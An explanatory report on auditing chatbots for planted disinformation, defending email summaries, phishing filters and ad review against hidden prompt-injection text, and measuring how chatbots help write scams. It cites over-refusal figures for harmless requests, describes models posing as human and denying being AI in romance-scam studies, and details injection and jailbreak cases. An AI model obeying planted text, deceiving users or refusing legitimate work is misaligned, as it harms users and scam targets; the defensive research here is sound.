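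The 5% average also hides large differences between chatbots. Microsoft's Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers that linked to Pravda. All 28 were responses to the narrower questions, where it linked to the network 35% of the time, but it rarely confirmed the claims. Google's Gemini never linked to Pravda, yet it gave 14 of the 21 false answers. An auditor who counted only links to Pravda would therefore have flagged Copilot and missed Gemini.

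A link can mislead people even when the answer is not false. Only four of the 34 answers used Pravda to support a false claim, but about a third of the others presented the network as one side in conflicting reports. Just one explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation.

### Manipulation or a shortage of better pages

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain these results better than grooming does. They argue that if the network had influenced chatbots broadly, links to it should also have appeared in answers about well-known claims, but none did. On their account, a reader will see such a story only if they ask a very specific question about a poorly covered topic and the chatbot's safeguards fail.

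The researchers wrote five of the test's questions from stories that only Pravda carried, so a search that found anything on those details was likely to find Pravda. The two explanations, deliberate planting and a shortage of reliable pages, can also both be true. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, describes how a false story that has filled fringe websites can spread into the pages that chatbots search and summarise. On that account, the shortage of reliable pages allows the planting to work.

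Alyukov and colleagues reply that Pravda republishes pro-Kremlin material wholesale, whether or not the Western press has covered the topic, and that a campaign aimed at data voids would concentrate on obscure stories. This is a fair argument that Pravda doesn't target data voids, but a network that publishes some 20,000 articles every two days will still fill many of them.

The argument matters most when choosing a remedy. If particular websites are the problem, a chatbot's developer can block them, though NewsGuard warns that the network keeps adding new addresses and that the same stories exist elsewhere. Fixing a shortage of reliable pages would require someone to write more of them.

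There is some evidence that publishing fact-checks helps chatbots reject false stories. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* describes a test of four leading models on 63 fabrications from eight influence operations. The models rejected 93% of the stories that at least one certified fact-checking organisation had debunked, compared with 76% of the rest. However, fact-checkers tend to choose prominent stories, which also attract other accurate coverage, so the fact-checks may account for only part of the gap. Some answers used the same vocabulary as the published corrections, which suggests that the models had learned from those corrections in training.

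### What the later audits found

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten chatbots repeated false news claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. These audits cover false news claims in general, not only those from Pravda. The Decoder, a technology news site, adds that the chatbots declined to answer 31% of the prompts in August 2024 and none in August 2025, after they gained live web search. Because they had stopped declining, the share of prompts on which they debunked the false claim must also have risen, from 51% to 65%. Among the prompts they did answer, the false share rose from 26% to 35%, which is a real decline in reliability but well short of a doubling.

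NewsGuard has also published a "fail rate", which counts both false answers and non-responses. The rate was 52% in the March 2025 audit of Pravda claims, but NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) gives 24% for claims from the same network. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports a fall from 40% to 25% in one month. The chatbots are unlikely to have improved that much so quickly, and the choice of claims is a more probable cause. In an audit of ten claims, replacing one that every chatbot debunks with one that every chatbot repeats raises the rate by ten points.

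The same caution applies to the figures for 2026. In January, 11 chatbots tested on ten false claims repeated them more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NewsGuard tested the same chatbots on ten claims again in May, but its announcement gives no rate.

In August the American broadcaster NPR published a test based on questions that NewsGuard researchers had written about 30 false stories, which China, Iran and Russia had promoted between December 2025 and July 2026. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that 12 of the six chatbots' 180 answers (7%) failed to challenge the false story. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv. In fact Russia had shelled it, and every chatbot caught the false premise.

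The 7% failure rate isn't evidence of progress from January's 28%, because the two tests used different chatbots, stories and rules for failure. Besides the 7% that failed, about three-quarters of the answers debunked the story, and nearly a fifth did neither clearly. In the fact-check study, the models similarly repeated only 3% of the fabrications, but another 16% of the answers would have left a reader unsure whether the story was true.

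NPR also put the same 30 questions to four search engines to see what people would have found without a chatbot. It counted a search as a failure when the relevant links on the first page offered only false information, which happened in 18 of 120 searches (15%). The AI summaries above the search results failed more often than the links did. Google's summaries mostly got the stories right, while Bing's appeared for fewer than half of the questions and failed on most of those. Google objected that many of the answers classed as failures still gave useful context and links, and that few people ask questions like these.

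### How often chatbots get ordinary news wrong

Chatbots also make mistakes about stories that nobody has tried to distort, so a false answer is not evidence of planting. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues measured these mistakes in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026). Each day for two weeks in February 2026, they asked six chatbots, with web search switched on, multiple-choice questions drawn from that day's BBC News reports in six languages. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, answered 95.6% correctly, compared with 85% for GPT-5 and 69% for the older GPT-4o mini.

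The chatbots got 1,497 of the 12,600 answers wrong, or 12%. The error rate is probably higher in everyday use, because people who ask about the news don't supply five possible answers. On another day's questions, accuracy was 16 to 17 percentage points lower on average when the chatbots had to write their own answers. Another reason to expect more errors in everyday use is that BBC reports are easier to find online than those of most news organisations.

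Most of the errors began with the search. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), the researchers' own summary, attributes 39% of them to chatbots finding nothing relevant enough and 33% to chatbots relying on a related page with different facts. For example, a BBC report in Hindi put India's share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%, but one chatbot answered 10% after finding an English-language trade website that gave 10–12%. Nobody had planted that page, but a suspicious auditor could mistake the error for the effect of a planted one.

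Suzgun and colleagues also introduced small factual errors into some of the English-language questions. The four leading chatbots in this test had answered 88% to 96% of the original questions correctly. On the altered questions, Grok 4 was correct 70% of the time and GPT-5 only 19%. The most easily misled model accepted the false facts 64% of the time.

The researchers had made up the false details themselves, so no network could have spread them in advance, yet some chatbots accepted them. The wording of a question that assumes a false story may therefore be enough to make a chatbot agree with it. NewsGuard's audit did not test invented details for comparison, so some of the false answers it found might have occurred even without the Pravda network.

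### Telling planted stories from ordinary mistakes

An auditor can add that comparison by also testing false stories that they have invented and never published, matched for topic and obscurity with the false stories known to be online. The auditor asks about each kind both neutrally and in a way that assumes the story is true. The figures below are invented.

| Share of answers that repeat the story | Neutral question | Leading question |
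|---|---|---|
| False stories already online | 12% | 30% |
| False stories nobody has published | 3% | 24% |

Of the 30%, 24 points appear without any planted page. Publishing the planted page adds about 9 points for neutral questions and 6 for leading ones, and only these differences can count as evidence that the planting worked.

The test also needs true stories that are as obscure as the false ones. All 13 questions from Alyukov and colleagues were about false claims, so a chatbot that answered "no" to everything would have had a perfect score despite being useless to a newsroom.

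If the product allows it, the auditor should repeat every question with web search switched off. A story that appears only with search on probably came from a page the chatbot had just found, while one that still appears without search came from training data or was fabricated. Switching search off also causes many ordinary errors, so this test also needs the unpublished stories for comparison. In the tests by Suzgun and colleagues, accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61% without search.

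To trace a false answer to its source, the auditor has to open each link and look for the claim on the page. Abu-Fadel cites a study from Washington University in St. Louis in which about 11% of the factual claims in Google's AI Overviews were not supported by the pages cited beside them. The outlet a chatbot names may also not be the real source. In NPR's test, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine Le Point. The magazine had never published the story, which came from a video that imitated its branding.

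The best evidence that a chatbot drew on a planted story is a detail that appears nowhere else. Germain's page credited him with 7.5 hot dogs, so a chatbot that gives that number must have taken it from his page or from someone who copied it. Propaganda stories often contain similar details, such as the $46 million that an official in Ukraine's defence ministry supposedly stole. The auditor can search for the earliest page with the figure and check who published it.

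Some audits also score the quality of the cited sources. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) counts only the cited websites that have a rating, and defines a credibility rate as the share of them rated mostly factual or better. This rate is useful for comparing products but can't replace reading the answers, because it drops when a chatbot cites Pravda to debunk it and doesn't drop when a chatbot repeats a Pravda story without a link.

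One run of each question is not enough. When Alyukov and colleagues compared repeated runs of the same question, Gemini's verdict differed 17% of the time and the other chatbots' 3% to 4%. But more runs can't make up for too few stories, so an auditor with time for 300 questions will learn more by asking about 60 stories five times each than about ten stories 30 times each.

The auditor should ask questions in the languages readers use. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, tested chatbots in seven languages for NewsGuard and found fail rates of over 50% in Russian and Chinese. But a high fail rate in one language doesn't prove that false stories were planted. Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots were least accurate in Hindi, at 79%, because they often relied on English-language pages that gave different facts.

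Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, recorded 39 major chatbot errors about false online claims in five months. Some chatbots began giving correct answers within days, often citing Full Fact's own articles, while others kept giving wrong ones. An auditor should therefore save each answer with its date and links, finish the test before publishing anything about the stories, and ask again a week or two later.

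An editor can check a suspicious answer in half an hour by asking the question again in several new conversations, in wording that doesn't assume the story is true, and then opening the links in the answers. If the false story disappears when the wording is neutral, the original question probably caused it. If the story keeps returning with the same unusual detail, and that detail leads to a site with a record of inventing news, the editor has good grounds to report that a planted story reached the chatbot. The answers can't show whether the publisher was aiming at chatbots or at human readers.

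## Protecting email summaries, scam filters and ad review from planted text

Language models now read many scam messages before the intended victim does. Mail programs may use these models to summarise emails, filters to spot phishing (messages that imitate a trusted sender to steal money or passwords), and advertising platforms to review paid pages. A scammer may want the model to repeat a lie to the reader or to let the scam through.

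### A false warning in an email summary

*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes a weakness that a researcher reported to 0DIN, a Mozilla programme that rewards people for finding flaws in AI products. The researcher showed that an email could contain text that was invisible to the recipient but still processed by Google's Gemini assistant. When the recipient asked for a summary, Gemini added a false security warning that appeared to come from Google and urged the recipient to act.

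The email needed no link or attachment, so a filter had less to inspect. 0DIN rated the risk moderate, because a scammer could send such emails in bulk but each victim would have to request a summary and then believe it.

This was a demonstration, and no victims are known. Eberly reports in *Invisible AI Prompt Threats Undermining Gmail Security* that Google replied in July 2025 that it had no evidence of real attacks of this kind and was already rolling out some defences. According to Android Authority, Google had also updated its models to spot such text and block phishing links. But researchers had reported similar attacks on Gemini in 2024, and Figueroa says the trick still worked after Google published its first defences.

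By April 2026 Google was saying it would have to keep working on the problem. According to Gavish, the company catalogues new attacks, generates variants of them and retrains its detectors on the results. It can also change fixed rules in its products, such as asking the user to confirm an action, faster than it can retrain a model. He says attacks on Gemini now succeed less often but gives no rate, so outsiders can't tell how well the 2025 trick would work today.

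The security company Forcepoint got a similar result from a summariser it built without safeguards, which it calls the most vulnerable way to build one. The result should therefore concern companies that write their own tools, but it shows little about Gmail. Forcepoint's first recommendation is to give the model only the text that the user can see. Figueroa also suggests instructing the model to ignore hidden text, but this is a weaker defence because it can work only if the software also passes on the code that marks the text as hidden.

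### Phishing messages written for the filter

Text aimed at AI filters has turned up in real phishing emails. *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2025) describes a fake notice about an expiring Gmail password from August 2025, which contained hidden text that seemed to be meant for automated analysis. A fake Booking.com invoice followed on 6 September, with hidden text telling language models to classify the email as harmless, according to SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners*. The invoice email's attachment exploited a Windows flaw for which a fix had existed since 2022. The SC Media article doesn't mention any victims or any filters that the text fooled.

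Most of the cases from 2026 contain no command. Bertiger and Wescott, of the email security company Sublime Security, found that scammers usually hide harmless filler, such as part of an Adidas newsletter or a passage from a romance novel, to make the message as a whole look like ordinary mail. Commands of the familiar kind make up less than 1% of what the company sees. Similarly, hidden skills far outnumber hidden commands in résumés.

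Two counts of these emails differ widely. Wescott told IT Brew that he had seen a few dozen distinct cases in one week, while Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) reports more than a million phishing emails with hidden filler between April and mid-July, roughly 10,000 a day. The counts are compatible because Barracuda counted every email in a large campaign about expiring gift cards and reward points. Neither company says what share of all email these messages make up.

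Both companies sell email filters, and both counted messages they had detected. Wescott said of the filler, "We did not see it work," but his count might not include messages that got past his company's filter.

It is also hard to know which filters the scammers were targeting. Spammers hid filler in emails before language models existed, because early spam filters scored an email by its proportion of suspicious words and harmless text lowered that proportion. SC Media's *Phishing emails target AI defenses with unique obfuscation* describes 40 emails that the security company KnowBe4 believes were padded to outweigh their malicious part. Kopriva (2026), in *"Comment stuffing" in an HTML phishing attachment*, examined an attachment that was about 97% padding. He thinks the most likely aim was to make an AI scan run out of time, but he calls this informed speculation.

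*Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) describes a 2026 campaign that was more clearly aimed at AI. The emails contained hidden text that imitated data from a web browser and read as if an AI assistant had written it. Sublime says it caught the emails, partly because the link led to an unknown site and the sender had never written to the company before.

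Such signs are useful because a scammer can't change them by rewriting the email. Microsoft (2025) gives this as the reason it could block a phishing campaign that had used AI to disguise its contents. The signs aren't foolproof, though. Some of the emails Sublime caught came from real business accounts that scammers had taken over, and the scammers Barracuda described used hijacked websites that passed the standard checks on a sender's identity.

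Scammers could also plant text on the websites their emails link to. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) found that such text misled AI tools that look for phishing sites, but found no clear examples of it on real phishing sites.

### How far rewording and planted text lower detection

A model can miss scams without any manipulation. *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues, 2026) tested how well nine older models could label 2,742 real messages as scam, clean or uncertain. The best model agreed with the human labels 65% of the time, while a program that always answered "scam" would have agreed 47% of the time. The task was hard partly because people had labelled 29% of the messages uncertain, meaning that even an expert would need more information, such as who sent the message, to decide.

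Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025), in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, used an easier test with only two labels and equal numbers of safe and phishing emails. GPT-4o was right 95% of the time, compared with 94% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 88% for Grok-3. They then took phishing emails that all three models had caught and had GPT-4o reword them in polished business English, which left 189 usable emails. They added six different commands to each one, one at a time, for 1,134 tests.

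| Model | Missed after rewording | Missed after rewording, with a planted command |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 of 189 (4.2%) | 13 of 1,134 (1.1%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24 of 189 (12.7%) | 33 of 1,134 (2.9%) |
| Grok-3 | 0 of 189 (0%) | 18 of 1,134 (1.6%) |

Little of the effect of rewording is due to chance, because the models missed at most one of the 189 emails in their original form. The planted commands seem to have backfired on two of the three models, perhaps because a crude command is the clearest sign of fraud in an otherwise polished message. If the commands had made no difference, Claude would have missed about 144 of the 1,134 emails instead of 33, and GPT-4o about 48 instead of 13.

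The study's highest rate for planted text was 12.3%, for Grok-3, in a separate test where the researchers added one command to 1,000 ordinary phishing emails. But without any command, Grok-3 had misjudged 12% of the set those emails came from, so the planted text may have had little effect.

Planted text disguised as evidence can work better than a command. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial system that returns probabilities instead of written answers. Without planted text, Jev caught 62% of phishing emails. Adding text that imitated a verdict from another safety system got between 19% and 29% of those emails past Jev. At 29%, Jev would catch only about 44% of phishing emails. The same kind of text never worked when Jev was judging whether a user's request was harmful.

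A specialised filter isn't necessarily safer. In the same study, another planted text made Llama Guard 3, a model built for safety checks, miss 62% of the phishing emails it had previously flagged.

### Why average accuracy says little about a targeted message

The clearest evidence comes from a test of email agents, models that can judge messages, answer them and follow links. In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) first gave six agents phishing emails from public collections. The agents caught every email and carried out none of the requests in them.

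The researchers then used a program that wrote new phishing emails, tested them on a given agent and kept the changes that fooled it more often. The emails relied on persuasion and contained no commands to the model. They combined the results into a score from 0 to 1, where higher is worse. Half of the score is the share of phishing emails the agent missed, three-tenths is the share of malicious requests it complied with, and the last fifth reflects its overall errors in telling phishing from legitimate email.

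Qwen3.7-Plus scored 0.12 on emails written without this feedback and 0.95 on emails adapted to it. An agent can score 0.95 only if it catches no more than about a tenth of the phishing emails and complies with more than 80% of them. The scores of Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed much less. Of nine other agents tested, four caught fewer than 10% of the emails and complied with more than 45%.

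The perfect results on public emails therefore did not show how well an agent would do against a determined scammer. Many of those emails date from the 2000s, and the models may have been trained on them.

A filter's average score can hide its failures on manipulated messages, even when the test set includes them. *Exposing LLM Vulnerabilities* (2024), an early study, used 530 ordinary scams, 126 reworded ones and 544 honest messages. A filter that missed every reworded scam but classified everything else correctly would have scored 89.5%.

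A filter's average detection rate is also only reliable if scammers send a typical mix of messages, and a scammer can instead keep sending whichever version gets through. Suppose a filter misses 5% of phishing emails. If its mistakes were independent, someone who tried 20 versions would have a 64% chance of getting at least one past it. Later copies of that version would probably pass too, so the filter would catch far fewer than 95% of them.

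Ordinary misses are also concentrated in certain kinds of scam. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) tested models on 175,430 real scam texts. They most often missed "wrong number" scams, in which a stranger appears to text the victim by mistake. These scams vary widely in topic and depend on the victim replying, so the first message may contain little to detect. A filter that does well on average can still offer little protection from them.

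Combining several models helps only when they make different mistakes. In *Scam Shield* (2025), several models vote, and if they disagree, a separate model trained on scams decides. If the voting models all miss a reworded scam, they agree, so it never reaches the specialised model.

### A scam advertisement written for an AI reviewer

In December 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a scam page advertising "military" glasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The scammer had also hidden text on the page instructing an AI system that reviews ads to approve it. The page contained 24 such attempts, apparently because the scammer hoped at least one would work.

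Unit 42 believes this is the first reported case of its kind. It knows of no confirmed success against an ad checker in use, and it doesn't report that anyone bought the glasses because a checker failed. It names no advertising platform, so there is no reply from an operator.

Attempts to get harmful material past AI moderators made up 9.5% of the planted instructions in Unit 42's records. Unit 42 doesn't say how many pages it examined or how many were advertisements, so its records can't be used to calculate how often advertisements contain such attempts.

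An ad platform that finds hidden text can respond more firmly than an employer who finds it in a résumé, because an honest advertiser has little reason to include hidden text meant for the reviewer. The platform can hold the ad until a person has checked the page and who is paying for the ad.

### False support numbers in AI answers

False customer-service numbers have known victims, unlike the attacks in the Gemini and ad-review cases. In 2025 Alex Rivlin, a property developer, searched Google for Royal Caribbean's phone number and called the one in the AI Overview. An impostor answered and took his card details. BABL AI's *Google AI Search Surfaces Scam Number, Dupes Traveler in Cruise Booking Fraud* reports that he agreed to pay $768 and later discovered bogus charges. According to Notebookcheck, the card company blocked the charges, so he lost no money.

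Slashdot's *Google's 'AI Overview' Pointed Him to a Customer Service Number* recounts that a Washington Post reporter found the same number falsely listed as the hotline of other cruise companies in both Google and ChatGPT. Android Authority describes a similar report from a Reddit user who had asked how to correct a misspelled name on a Southwest Airlines booking. The user warned that the people who answer that number try to charge callers hundreds of dollars.

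Swiggy, an Indian food delivery company, has no customer telephone line, but Tech Edition (2025) found that Google's AI Mode listed three numbers for it. One belonged to a Swiggy service for business partners, and the other two appeared in no official directory. Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray* reports that someone who called a supposed number for Swiggy's grocery service was asked to share their screen and accept a payment request. The caller became suspicious after the call.

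A 65-year-old man who searched Google for a Swiggy call centre lost more than US$3,000, the largest loss in these reports. It isn't clear whether he got the number from an AI answer or an ordinary search result. The scam is also common without AI answers, and the director of victim support at AARP, an American organisation for older people, calls customer-service scams "an everyday occurrence". These cases therefore can't show whether AI answers have created more victims or only changed where some of them find the number.

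Scammers plant false customer-service numbers on many websites, and AI answers repeat them. A company without a telephone line is an extreme example of a data void, because any number published for it is false. Swiggy states on its website that it has no customer line, but AI Mode still produced numbers for it, so publishing the correct information isn't always enough. Notebookcheck warns that a second search can present the same false number as genuine. The company's own app or a bill it has sent is a safer source.

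### Checks for an email or fraud team

The team should test each system on its own, with harmless test text, since success in one says little about another.

| System | Test | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Email summary | Hide a harmless code word in test emails | The code word appears in a summary |
| Email summary | Compare the summary with the visible email | The summary contains a phone number, link or warning that the email doesn't |
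| Scam filter | Reword or pad phishing emails that the filter reliably catches | An email that it caught every time now gets through repeatedly |
| Scam filter | Find messages that the model refused to judge or didn't finish reading | The messages went to the inbox |
| Email agent | Give it test emails that ask for invented secrets | It drafts a reply containing the secret |
| Ad review | Compare the reasons for approval with the displayed page | The reasons cite an approval or a fact that the page doesn't show |
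| AI answers | Ask several chatbots and search tools for the company's support number | Any number that isn't on the company's own list |

About 300 phishing emails are enough for the third test, the same sample size as in the acceptance test for a résumé screen. If the filter missed reworded emails at the same rate as Claude Sonnet 4, about 38 of the 300 would get through. The team should report results by type of scam, since an average could hide a complete failure on one type.

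The fourth test, of how the filter handles a refusal, is easy to forget. One commercial service refused to judge 6,149 of the scam texts in *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, about 3.5%, because it flagged their content as inappropriate. If a filter treats a refusal as a pass, those messages reach the user. They should go to a person or a second filter instead.

Tests of an agent need to report detection and compliance separately. In the tests by Tan and colleagues, the Grok and GPT agents often failed to identify adapted phishing emails but complied with them less often than Qwen did. An agent could also identify a phishing email but report it only after answering it.

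False alarms on honest email matter too, in every language the staff use. When Hasan and colleagues translated honest emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi, Claude Sonnet 4's false alarm rate rose from 2.4% to an average of 24.1%. Hidden text alone is a poor reason to block an email, because many legitimate newsletters hide a short line for the inbox preview. As with résumés, it is better to remove hidden text before the filter reads the email. IRONSCALES, another email security company, advises removing padding first as well.

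Finally, the team should look for scams that have already got through, which a vendor's count of blocked messages doesn't include. It can search delivered mail for emails with far more hidden than visible text and have a person read a sample. If several staff report an email that the filter rated safe, the team should remove the remaining copies, add the email to its tests and check whether anyone replied.

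## Measuring how much chatbots help people write scams

Besides planting text to steer somebody else's model, a scammer can ask a chatbot to write a scam. How much this helps depends on whether the chatbot complies, whether its text deceives people, and whether criminals take more money as a result. Researchers have tested the first two. Nobody has measured the effect on criminals' income, although AI developers, former scam workers and the FBI each have part of the evidence.

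### Whether chatbots comply

In 2025 Reuters reporters asked ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI for emails that would deceive older people. The chatbots mostly refused requests that openly mentioned fraud, according to Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, reprinted in the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2025). But a chatbot sometimes refused a request, then fulfilled it minutes later in a new conversation, and all six eventually wrote deceptive emails. When Reuters told Google about Gemini's answers, Google retrained the chatbot but declined to describe the changes.

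*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) measured how often six models complied with requests for phishing messages. Heiding and Lermen sent each model 40 requests, in four groups of ten that differed in how openly they stated a harmful purpose and how they tried to get past the safety training. Another model judged the 240 answers and counted an answer as compliance if it contained a phishing message, even one with a warning attached. Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher, also worked with Reuters on its test.

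GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 complied least often. The other four models each complied with at least 70% of the requests in at least one group. That figure is rough, because seven out of ten is compatible with a true rate between 35% and 93%. Some requests didn't mention a crime, so a model may have complied with them only because it failed to infer their purpose.

For current models, the closest figures are refusal rates for harmful requests in general, not for scams specifically. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), six recent models refused between 59.7% and 98.4% of the requests in published test sets, depending on the model and the set. These figures count only refusals that the model wrote, and do not count requests that a provider's filter blocked before the model answered. Only Claude Opus 5 had a substantial rate of such blocks.

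Refusing more often can also block legitimate requests. The same six models refused between 15% and 45% of a set of harmless requests designed to look suspicious. The problem is worse with fraud because, as Heiding and Lermen point out, a malicious message and a legitimate one can be identical. For example, a real charity's appeal and a fake charity's appeal may differ only in who receives the money.

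A model has even less to refuse in a romance scam, because most of the messages are ordinary friendly conversation. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studied "romance-baiting", in which a scammer befriends or courts someone over weeks and then steers them into a fake investment. The researchers told three models to pose as a human and then asked them in 300 separate sessions whether they were AI, and none said yes.

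Filters that check conversations did no better. The researchers invented 250 romance-baiting conversations that stopped before anyone asked for money, and ran them through three moderation tools. No tool flagged more than 19%, and the flags were always for the wrong reason, such as mistaking a teasing compliment for harassment. Yet one of the tools, Llama Guard 3, caught 98% of invented tax scams, which contain threats and urgent demands. How well a developer blocks phishing requests is therefore a poor guide to how well it blocks romance scams.

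### Whether the emails deceive people

Heiding and Reuters tested the emails on 108 older volunteers from a seniors' community and a computer club in California. The reporters had made several dozen emails with five of the chatbots, leaving out Gemini, and chose the nine that seemed most likely to deceive. Each volunteer received one to three of these. Twelve volunteers, or 11%, clicked a link, which opened a page explaining the study.

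The test included no emails written by people, so it can't show whether the chatbots helped. Carrier Management cites a figure from the security company Proofpoint, whose clients' employees fell for 5.8% of the practice phishing emails their employers sent. This isn't directly comparable with the test's 11%, which is a share of people, not emails. Of the 268 emails the researchers sent, only 4.5% drew a click. The comparison is still weak, because Proofpoint's figure covers office workers and the test used retired volunteers, but it gives no sign that the chatbots' emails were unusually effective.

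The 11% is also uncertain because it comes from only 108 people. The true rate among similar volunteers could be between about 6% and 19%. Choosing the most convincing emails probably raised the measured rate, while telling the volunteers that they were in a study about emails may have lowered it.

Heiding and Lermen describe Meta's models as the most successful, with eight clicks from 91 emails. DeepSeek's 40 emails and GPT's 33 drew none. (The counts for the five chatbots add up to 269, one more than the stated total.) Carrier Management says the study was not designed to compare chatbots, and the small number of emails from each makes comparisons unreliable. If every email had the same 4.5% chance of a click, 33 emails would draw none about one time in five.

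An earlier experiment did compare chatbots with people. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 participants, mainly at universities, and randomly divided them into four groups.

| Email | How personal it was | Share who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, toned down until mail programs accepted it | Mentioned a research seminar | 12% |
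| Written by human experts | One email for the whole group | 54% |
| Written by AI | Tailored to each person | 54% |
| Written by AI, then checked by a person | Tailored to each person | 56% |

The AI matched the experts, but with only about 25 people in each group, the true difference could be as much as 28 percentage points in either direction. The paper reports a 54% click rate among the 25 people who received unchecked AI emails, but no whole number of clicks out of 25 gives 54%, so one of those figures is slightly off.

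The AI tool searched the web for each person's projects and colleagues, while the experts knew only that their readers were students or researchers. The AI's emails therefore used much more personal information, but they got no more clicks. An expert with the same information might have done better than either. The gap between 12% and 54% shows that a careful, relevant email works better than toned-down spam, whether a person or an AI writes it.

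The participants had told the researchers what they studied or worked on, and they expected targeted marketing emails, so 54% isn't a realistic rate for an ordinary inbox either.

The experiment's clearest result was the time the AI saved. The researchers did the work by hand for four targets and spent an average of 34 minutes on each, including 23 minutes looking up the person. Checking and correcting the AI's work took less than three minutes. Without a check, the AI needed no human time and cost about four cents per email.

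*Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a survey that asked people which made-up workplace emails they would click, reports that research on persuasiveness is mixed. It notes that cheaper messages aren't necessarily convincing, since a wrong detail about someone's job can expose the fraud.

A company that already sends its staff practice phishing emails could make the missing comparison by giving a human writer and a chatbot the same facts and randomly choosing which version each employee receives. To have a good chance of telling a 5% click rate from a 7% one, it would need about 2,200 employees in each group, far more than any of these experiments had.

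### A week of conversation

To test whether a model can win someone's trust over time, which a single email can't show, Gressel and colleagues had 22 people exchange text messages with two partners every day for a week. The participants believed both partners were human, but one was an AI agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The other was a person from the researchers' university with six hours of training based on scammers' methods.

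At the end, the participants rated each partner on three standard questionnaires about trust and connection. The AI's combined score was higher (p = 0.007), and chance alone would produce a gap this large in fewer than 1 in 100 such studies. The difference was clear for emotional trust and feeling connected, but chance could plausibly explain the results for reliability and a separate measure of online trust.

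Each partner also asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of participants (about ten people) and the human partners with 18% (about four). The probability of a gap this large arising by chance depends on how many people installed both apps. It is about 3% if all four who installed the human partner's app also installed the AI's, and about 18% if none of them did.

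The two requests also differed. The human partners recommended a puzzle game and the AI recommended a productivity app, each with its own pretext, so some participants may simply have preferred one app. The human partners were not scammers, who have months of practice and may face violence if they fail. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out before the end. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending savings to a stranger.

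The result on trust is stronger, and much of the AI's advantage may come from attentive replies rather than skill with words. Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI partner, and one called it "a very good listener". A worker in a scam compound may handle dozens of conversations at once, whereas a model can reply attentively to every victim.

### What scammers use chatbots for

Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations in Southeast Asia, most of them victims of human trafficking. The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people interviewed from then on said they had used ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to polish their wording, translate messages and draft replies to victims. Three former forced workers gave Reuters similar accounts. These people came mostly through charities and survivor networks, so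 they can't represent scammers in general.

In one division of about 300 people at a scam company in Myanmar, 87% of the staff did scripted text work that a model might be able to take over. But nobody described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. The main obstacle was that trafficked workers still cost less than access to a model. Senior staff also reserved for themselves the final stage, in which the victim hands over money.

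AI developers also see how scammers use chatbots, through the accounts they ban. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to run fake dating profiles, invent investment experts and forge documents. The network also used it for office work, such as keeping records of workers' debts. OpenAI estimates from the scammers' messages that they may have been in contact with hundreds of targets. Some messages mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI couldn't verify this and doesn't know the total.

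Some groups have begun to automate conversations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia. The agency used both an automated chatbot and staff who typed requests into ChatGPT, a combination OpenAI calls unusual.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and describes a network of fake dating apps. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones, so they don't show how common such fraud is.

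Google's reports focus more on break-ins at organisations. In February 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described productivity gains for attackers in research, deception and malicious software. Social Media Today reports that, at about that time, Google said AI did not yet "fundamentally alter the threat landscape". By May, the group was describing a move towards "industrial-scale" use. That could mean fraud has grown too, but neither report measures the losses from it. By July Google was also suing scammers, according to Schneier on Security's *Google Is Suing Chinese Scammers Who Are Using Gemini* (2026).

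| Source | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | What banned users did with the company's own models | Scammers it didn't catch, and most of what victims paid |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group | Misuse of Gemini, and break-ins that Google helps to investigate | Most fraud against private individuals |
| Gressel and colleagues | Daily work inside scam compounds | Scammers who work elsewhere |
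| FBI | Losses that victims report | AI that the victim didn't notice or mention |

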